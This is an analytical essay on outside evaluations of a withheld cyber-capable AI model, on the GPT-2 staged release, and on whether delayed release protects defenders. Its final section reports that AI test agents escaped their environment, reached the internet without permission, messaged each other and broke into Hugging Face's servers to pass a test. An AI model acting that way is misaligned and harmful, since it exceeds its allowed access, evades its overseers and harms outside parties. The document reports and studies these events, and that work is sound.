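Patel's argument against private use and the developers' argument for it both start from a company's own judgement that its model is dangerous. Outsiders spent much of 2026 trying to check that judgement for Mythos Preview. A few had access to the model, while the rest had to work from Anthropic's description of it and a handful of repaired flaws.

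### What Anthropic published and what it left out

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the April announcement, describes tests of the model at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. They started each copy on a different file so that hundreds of copies would not find the same flaw. Another copy then reviewed the reports and threw out trivial ones. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

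Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessors on about a thousand open-source projects, scoring the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets. Mythos Preview also outperformed its predecessors in the Firefox experiment, with its 181 working exploits, but that test was easier than a real attack. As Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out, each of the 250 attempts started from a crash that someone had already found, and Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other defences. Nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

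Maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues described many of them without naming the software, and acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They promised to replace each published hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. However, the hashes can't prove that a flaw was serious or that a cheaper model would have missed it.

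Critics soon noticed other gaps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, objected in *The Observer* that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that aren't real). In *The Guardian* she added that the restricted release kept independent experts from evaluating the claims. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer complained in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on flyingpenguin, that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card had no count of zero-days or breakdown by severity. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave a rough count in the technical account it published the same day.

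The missing false-positive rate is harder to excuse, because a list of a thousand reported flaws burdens a maintainer more than it helps if 900 of them aren't real. Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but did not say how many reports the contractors had rejected. They mentioned seeing no false positives in FFmpeg, but the flaws there were memory errors, which are the easiest kind to get right because a separate tool can confirm each one automatically.

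### Simulated attacks at the AI Security Institute

The most thorough early check came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

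Those challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack strings many steps together. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first survey to complete takeover and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

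The networks were easier targets than most well-run companies. They were small, had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model already had access when it started. It was also not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Weak defences are common, so this finding is hardly comforting, but it is much narrower than Anthropic's warning about economies and national security.

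The tests may have understated the danger because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

### What users found

Anthropic published its first overall error rates on 22 May, more than six weeks after the announcement. By then some users had reported their own figures.

| Who judged the findings | What they judged | Result |
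|---|---|---|
| Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| curl's security team | 5 flaws that the model's report called confirmed | 1 real flaw, of low severity |
| Palo Alto Networks | Findings in its own products from Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together | About 30% false |
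| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs in its own systems | A better false-positive rate than human testers, in its team's view; no figure |

The error rate from Palo Alto Networks comes from Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. It covers three models, though people have quoted it as the rate for Mythos Preview alone, and it fell as the company gave the models more information about the software they were searching. The company still found 75 bugs, compared with the usual 5 to 10 a month.

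Anthropic's own rate looks much better, but it may make the model look better than it is. According to Echo, a software security company cited by Help Net Security, the reviewers probably did not get a random sample, so the rate may apply only to the best candidates. About 21,000 of the 23,019 candidate flaws had received no review outside Anthropic.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its detection. The reviewers accepted 1,587 flaws as real and kept 69% of them in the top two severity categories, well below the 89% exact agreement that Anthropic had reported in April from a smaller sample. In a set of 27 published flaws, the model rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after outside scoring. One of the other seven required an attacker who already held a privileged internal credential. Such requirements are hard to determine from source code alone, because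 they depend on how people install and run the software.

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Garrity also found 202 flaws marked as fixed and 245 withdrawn, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of reviewed findings were real.

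The ledger isn't enough to confirm or refute Anthropic's claim, because more than 2,000 reports were still waiting for a fix. Withdrawals make up 9% of its 2,736 entries, which would fit the claim if every other entry proved sound. But they make up 55% of the entries that had been either repaired or withdrawn, and if the rest went the same way, the claim would be badly wrong. Anthropic's figures were also inconsistent, with 421 repaired flaws on its dashboard and 202 in its ledger.

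curl's experience became the sceptics' favourite example. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts that he signed a contract for access and then waited for weeks, until someone who had the model offered to run the scan for him. His team had expected a long list. Besides the one low-severity flaw, they got three false positives, an ordinary bug that the model had mistaken for a security problem, and about twenty well-explained minor bugs. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", though he allowed that the model might do better elsewhere.

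Mythos Preview did better on Firefox, where it accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that the developers fixed in April, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester. The essay argues that even an excellent tool can be expected to find few flaws in curl, which is small, does little compared with a browser, and has had unusually careful testing. That is right, but it also supports Stenberg's point, because tools that anyone could buy had already found much of what the model might have found in curl.

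### How far ahead was it?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence on 11 June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from writing exploits, two abilities that Anthropic's announcement had presented together.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had found the two models equal, which Epoch AI concluded was partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners got in April. Several of the older benchmarks were also so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

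ExploitBench, a newer and harder test, shows the gap better. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to the essay on overstated capabilities, Mythos Preview reached the top level of control on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

However, Epoch AI's index is not a fully independent review, because it relies partly on tests that Anthropic built or supported. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four sources: ExploitBench, a similar test called ExploitGym, AISI's simulations and a benchmark that Anthropic built and ran itself. Anthropic also supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, and AISI's results point the same way.

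The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the rise, but so could the credits, worth up to $100 million, that Anthropic had just handed out for finding flaws. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. The later evidence on severity does not fit well with the claim about better judgement.

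Direct comparisons between models are few and don't agree. XBOW, a security company with early access, found Mythos Preview substantially better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws in websites from their code alone, though GPT-5.5 was cheaper and probably the better choice for most work. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one class of web flaw. But Semgrep, which sells its own scanner, graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and the product it tested was set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

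### AISLE's experiment with small models

The experiment that most shaped public opinion tested small, cheap models instead of Mythos Preview. It came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws. Within two days of the announcement, his *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that these models could recover much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased.

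Fort took two of the flaws whose details Anthropic had published, one in the operating system FreeBSD and the old flaw in OpenBSD. He cut out the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw and sent it to eight models with some context. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no way to run code.

The FreeBSD flaw is a textbook mistake in which the program copies network data into a space that may be too small for it. Fort told the models that the function handled network data and identified the value an outsider could control. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

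The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on how the program compares numbers so large that they wrap around. Fort's prompt included a hint to consider wraparound, but only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

After publication, a reader pointed out that the smallest model also wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran each model on the repaired function three times and published the results, though they weaken his headline claim. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repair every time. The smallest model, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the repaired code vulnerable in every run. Their answers about the original code were more than lucky guesses, since they had worked out roughly how far the data would overflow. But someone who didn't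 already know which code was flawed could not have told their correct reports from their false ones.

This is why recognising a flaw in selected code differs so much from finding one in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw, and two models each flag all 10. The first model also flags half of the sound functions, so it produces 5,005 alarms, of which about one in 500 is real. The second flags only 1% of the sound functions, so it produces about 110 alarms, of which about one in 11 is real. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that included only the flawed functions.

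Fort's evidence on exploits was even weaker. He told the models which protections the FreeBSD system lacked and asked how an attacker might proceed. They described plausible plans, but nobody ran them, and no model found the technique Mythos Preview had used to get around the main practical obstacle. Fort suggested that this kind of invention may be what sets the stronger model apart. He also wrote that his results were an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan, and that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He claimed only that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive the abilities were, and that defenders need discovery and repair more often than working exploits.

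Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the missing step by giving five public models the whole file containing each flaw, eight times per model, and asking them to find the vulnerability. None did so reliably. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the single function, the results improved a lot, and on the FreeBSD flaw Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in all eight runs. So finding the right place to look was a large part of the difficulty.

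But Semgrep's result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was needed. Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and one of them found the famous flaw. Eight failures by another model are weak evidence of how that model would do in a thousand runs. A fair test would give every model the same budget and the same freedom to run code, and would count false alarms as well as real flaws found.

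AISLE moved closer to such a test with a small scanning program that picks out suspicious code. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program, using small models, repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. AISLE did not claim this for the OpenBSD flaw.

Public discussion went well beyond this. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* claimed in its headline that small models hunt "the same cybersecurity bugs", although Fort had given his models the code that contained them. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* inferred from early outside testing that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's simulations. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was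 better than other models at finding flaws. His main evidence in an earlier video was AISLE's research, and according to the essay on overstated capabilities, he advises AISLE.

Enthusiasts exaggerated too. Axios wrote that Anthropic had warned of tens of thousands of bugs when it unveiled the model, but the company had said thousands.

### Checks that need permission and checks that don't

Outsiders could test Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's permission, given directly or through a partner, so anyone without it could test only other models. Almost every disagreement over the evidence stems from this restriction.

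Test results can still be useful when testers need the developer's permission, because access has not stopped some of them from reporting failures or criticising the hype. AISI published the simulation that the model failed as well as the one it completed. Stenberg accepted a free scan from Anthropic's programme and then called the hype marketing. Cisco, a launch partner, warned in a guide for security teams that frontier models make plausible but wrong claims often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless".

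Access can end, though, as it did in June when the US export controls cut AISI off from Mythos, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Readers of AISI's reports also have to trust its results, since they can't repeat the tests. AISI is more credible than Anthropic because it has no model to sell, but its reports still offer a different kind of assurance from an experiment that any competent outsider can run.

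Outsiders found the weak points in AISLE's claim within days, but they could not test Anthropic's 181 exploits in the same way. Fort published the full transcripts, so readers could see the hints in his prompts, and one reader used a copy of the repaired code to expose the false-positive problem. After AISLE released its scanning program, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reported mixed results from an independent researcher's run of it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models.

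As Anthropic discloses more of the flaws its model found, outsiders can slowly test parts of its claim. *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026) describes how, by late May, a programmer had collected nine flaws from the company's public records, restored the code to its state before each repair, and started testing whether other models could find them blind. Such a benchmark can show that another model finds some of the published flaws, but not how many of the unpublished ones it would have missed.

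### Which parts of the danger claim held up

The claim about exploits is well supported. AISI's results and the newer benchmarks both show a large jump, and no outside test of the April version contradicts it, though Anthropic is still the only source for the Firefox figure. It is also well established that the model found a great many real flaws. But nobody has shown that it was much better at finding them than public models would have been on the same budget. The model's severity ratings were also too high, and Anthropic partly relied on them when it claimed thousands of serious flaws.

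Premise 1 also requires that general access would have caused serious harm. Nobody has confirmed this, and no benchmark could do so alone, because the harm depends on who would have used the model and how quickly defenders would have reacted. Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, made the reasonable forecast that wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

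Outsiders could have tested whether Mythos Preview lets novices produce working exploits. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. The number of potential attackers grows much more if ordinary people can do this than if only experts can. An outside body could have given some novices Mythos Preview and others a public model, then compared how far they got. None of the published evaluations did this. Palo Alto Networks' product chief, Lee Klarich, told Axios that attackers would need less time than defenders to learn to use these models well, but he was talking about people who already know how to attack.

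Several organisations could have answered the other open questions earlier. In April, Anthropic had contractors' verdicts on 198 reports and could have published how many the contractors rejected. It could also have given Opus 4.6 the same thousand runs on OpenBSD. The launch partners had Mythos Preview, every public model and code they knew better than anyone. Any of them could have run the equal-budget comparison that is still missing. Stenberg was ready to look in April but did not get his report until 6 May. Epoch AI's review, the first to separate the strong part of the claim from the weak part, came out two days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale.

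## Does delay buy protection?

Withholding Mythos Preview could only delay wider access to its abilities, since Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have similar models within a year. The delay protects people only if someone uses it to make the model's abilities less harmful by the time others have them. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 is a completed example, and the Mythos delay has lasted long enough to assess what defenders have done during it.

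### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

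OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, some of whom said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

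At first OpenAI set no release schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it switched to a staged release, as MIT Technology Review later described. It published four sizes of the model: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it gave four research partners early access to the larger versions.

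Two of the partners studied the danger directly. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on texts from four extremist ideologies, including white supremacism and jihadism, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. The partners confirmed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone was attempting it.

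OpenAI itself looked for attempts to misuse GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company found people discussing misuse, but no malicious code and few explicit plans. These people showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. The paper attributes the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so the warning may have given some people the idea of misusing the model.

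This monitoring could not detect the people most able to do harm. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state agencies and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Detection research made some progress, but not enough to provide a reliable defence. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 100, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts but also 495 written by people, so most of its flags would be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It published the 95% detector anyway, acknowledging that this would also help people evade it.

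By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some also chose not to publish. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to release his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But two students at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. After that, OpenAI's refusal to release the full version did little to stop anyone determined to use such a model. A delay of this kind lasts only until the least cautious group that can build the model decides to publish it.

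In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. One would expect this if GPT-2 had never been dangerous, but also if the delay had worked, either by keeping the model from people who would have misused it or by giving everyone else time to become more sceptical of what they read. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is therefore almost no help in judging whether the nine-month delay was worthwhile.

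From November anyone could run the full model, alter it and use it without supervision, and the defences were a mediocre detector and some public warnings. If the delay had been preventing a large amount of fake news, those defences would probably not have stopped it after the release. The blogger thezvi judged that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, which suggests that the delay prevented little. OpenAI could not have known this in February, and waiting nine months for the full model was a fairly small sacrifice for finding out.

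### When did the Mythos delay end?

Whether delay buys protection depends on who needed to be kept from the ability. OpenAI had a comparable model almost at once. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* relays an Ars Technica report that AISI, the British testing institute, had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview on its cyber tests. On exploit writing, Mythos Preview kept a clear lead, and Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. But a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers gives attackers the ability only if they can get it to help them, and OpenAI reserved its most permissive cyber models for vetted users.

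Ordinary customers got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. It was the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but filters diverted risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that, according to Axios, lacked the reasoning ability to carry them out. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filters too cautious at first, so they would also divert some legitimate security and scientific work.

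In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, summed up seven years of announcements that models were too dangerous to release as "Scare, hype, release." He took the latest case as evidence of this pattern, pointing out that the world had not ended and that a model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release in April was for sale two months later, after the company had "tacked some guardrails on". In the meantime, Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply. Marcus also noted that the names on the GPT-2 announcement included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later moved to Anthropic.

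He is right about the names, but an honest staged release would follow the same sequence. A real warning also attracts attention, and a cautious developer also releases the model once it thinks it can. The two cases differ in what the companies released. In 2019 OpenAI published the model it had withheld, with no safeguards and no way to recall it. In 2026 Anthropic sold a guarded version that it could switch off, and kept the version with fewer safeguards for approved users. If the safeguards worked, this was reasonable even if the danger remained after two months.

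Marcus gives no evidence that they didn't. Some arrived within days, in the Amazon report that led to the US export controls, though Anthropic considered the gap minor. Marcus's remark that the world had not ended is an even weaker argument, because the public did not have the model during those two months, so the lack of disaster fits Anthropic's account as well as his.

Attackers who wanted such a model without any safeguards had to wait for open weights. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short, separate tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, in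 simulated attacks on whole networks. Safeguards on GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, hardly hindered AISI's tests. AISI said the lag gave defenders time to prepare, but warned that its figures could not predict how soon open models would make the same big jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements gave broadly similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and a later model, GLM-5.3. The gap looked wider on exploit writing. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in the Chrome browser.

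Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Defenders had about seven months between the April announcement and the publication of the weights. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight model did so in five.

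Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, since the network simulations test a broader mix of skills. But for attacks like the ones AISI simulates, attackers can now download most of what they would gain from a public release of Mythos 5. This comparison doesn't cover Anthropic's newer models.

### What defenders did with seven months

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. The company and its contractors had reported 5,087 of these to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the company knew that 629 of the reported flaws had been repaired.

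The best-known figure is lower, at about 4% of reported flaws fixed. It comes from Garrity's second review of Anthropic's public ledger, done for VulnCheck and reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity found that 217 of the 5,083 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own count gives about 12%.

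KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, compared the two. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have published a repair for, even if they didn't answer the report. The ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed," so the larger number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results damning because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. KIberblick also mentions that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain its sharp tone.

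The share of reported flaws that have been repaired has doubled since 22 May, but it is still low. On that date, 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 repaired, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Reports have more than tripled since then, so the number without a known repair has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

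Some of those reports describe no real danger. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the reported flaws, while Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers and warned that they might include false positives. Curl's maintainers have published 34 recent reports, of which they rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and have yet to assess nine. According to KIberblick, curl now receives so many reports from all sources that since 26 October it has accepted those of low or medium severity only as public issues, which anyone can read before the flaw is fixed.

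There were too few people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It gave two other reasons for the low number of repairs: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period, and it had probably missed some repairs made without an announcement. The first reason no longer applies to flaws reported in the spring, because the 90 days have passed.

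In September, Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. In one case described by VulnCheck, AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied the repair well before Anthropic reported it. The early repair was good for OpenSSL's users, but it also shows that Anthropic was not alone in being able to find such flaws, and an attacker might have found the same one.

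The record looks much better outside the ledger, which leaves out what partners repair in their own products. Developers repaired 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help, more than the ledger marks as fixed in total. By late May, Palo Alto Networks had shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and repairing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic's May update did not give a total for partners' repairs to their own products, the most important number missing from the case for the delay.

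Anthropic also reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. These repairs are a weak argument for withholding Mythos Preview, because attackers could look for the same flaws with public models. They do show how much faster repair goes when companies search their own code. Anthropic gave the same explanation, adding that open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who hear about the flaw from somebody else.

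### Did the delay prevent attacks?

Nobody has published direct evidence that the delay bought protection. In Anthropic's clearest example of an attack stopped with Mythos Preview, the model helped a partner bank detect a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank benefited from having access, but this did not involve repairing software before attackers caught up, and a public model might have detected the fraud too.

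VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be true, but the number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws in time. The quiet months after the GPT-2 announcement are ambiguous in the same way. VulnCheck's count also covers only flaws that are already public.

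*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that strained the people who respond to security emergencies. Lambert thought it looked like the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. The wave came while Anthropic was still restricting its strongest cyber models, so withholding them did not prevent a crisis. It could still have delayed the crisis or made it smaller, since a general release in April might have brought the same wave in spring, before anyone had prepared.

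Researchers could now run a better test by counting successful attacks since November on both the software that Glasswing partners scanned and similar software that the programme left out. If the head start worked, attackers should have had less success against the scanned software, at least through flaws that already existed in April. The comparison would have to account for the partners being unusually attractive targets with unusually good security teams.

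### Calculating the value of a head start

A simple calculation clarifies the disagreement. Suppose a new AI model can find *N* serious flaws in some software, and each flaw still unrepaired when attackers gain the same ability causes one unit of harm on average. If everyone gets the model on the same day, all *N* flaws are unrepaired and the harm is *N*. If defenders get it first and repair a share *s* of the flaws before attackers catch up, the harm falls by *sN*.

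But looking for flaws also creates some danger. Let *u* be the share of flaws that someone has reported but nobody has repaired by then. More people know about these flaws, and a report can leak. Let *e* be the extra harm this adds, as a fraction of the harm from an ordinary open flaw. The benefit of the head start is then

benefit = *N* × (*s* − *e* × *u*)

The share repaired, *s*, is the number of months before attackers catch up multiplied by the share of flaws that defenders repair each month. The table compares two invented cases, each with 1,000 flaws and *e* set at 0.2.

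| | Long lead, fast repair | Short lead, slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Months before attackers have the ability | 7 | 3 |
| Share repaired each month | 8% | 2% |
| Flaws repaired in time | 560 | 60 |
| Flaws reported but still open | 100 | 400 |
| Extra harm from those reports | 20 | 80 |
| Total harm, compared with 1,000 without a head start | 460 | 1,020 |

The head start prevents more than half the harm when the lead is long and repair is fast. With a short lead and slow repair, it delays nearly all the harm by three months, and the unrepaired reports make the total slightly worse than if everyone had started together. At that rate of repair, with 400 reports still open, defenders would need a four-month head start to avoid this extra harm.

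The partners' products probably resemble the first case. The Firefox developers, for example, controlled the code, had engineers to repair it and could send the fixes straight to users. The open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger are closer to the second case, although they had the full seven months. With 629 repairs and about 4,460 reports still open, the programme did more good than harm there only if a report makes an open flaw less than 14% more dangerous. That is probably true, because maintainers keep most serious reports confidential and many of the others describe no real flaw. But the gain is small, because the repairs cover less than 2% of the candidates the models had found. Most of the real flaws among those candidates were still open to anyone who downloaded a comparable model in November.

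The model leaves out some benefits and costs. A postponed attack is better than an immediate one, since a hospital benefits from staying online all summer even if criminals get in during the winter. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the software's maintainer publishes a repair, but many users take weeks or months to install repairs. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can prompt attacks on users who haven't installed it yet. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

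In the second case, doubling the rate of repair would fix as many flaws in time as doubling the length of the lead. A developer has little control over the lead, which depends on when competitors catch up and whether they publish their weights. It can do much more to speed up repair. Partners can use their Anthropic credits to write repairs as well as find flaws, but volunteers still have to check and ship the repairs to open-source software. The scanner that Anthropic launched for open-source projects in October does little to reduce the volunteers' work, because maintainers who request a scan have to sort through the results themselves.

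## Have developers been safe keepers?

A head start for defenders lasts only while the developer keeps the model away from attackers and under control on its own computers. Premise 3 of the argument for withholding is that the developer will do both. In 2026, outsiders learned a lot about how well developers had done so, much of it from the developers themselves.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

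Unauthorized people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day the company announced the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes them as a small group who talked on a private Discord channel. Fortune (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later.

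Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and that it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Neither account mentions stolen weights, so Anthropic could presumably still shut the group out. It could not have done so if the group had copied the weights.

The harm was probably small, but restricted access is safer than general access only if the developer knows who is using the model. In this case, unauthorized people used it from the first day, and Anthropic's statement did not indicate that its own monitoring had detected them. Just Security saw this as another reason not to depend on a company's goodwill. But Anthropic wanted to keep these people out and failed. A law against releasing the model wouldn't have stopped them either, though a legal security standard might have.

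### Models that broke into real systems

The most serious known case began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to pass the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

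OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw in late May that agents were, without permission, reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed within days. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems.

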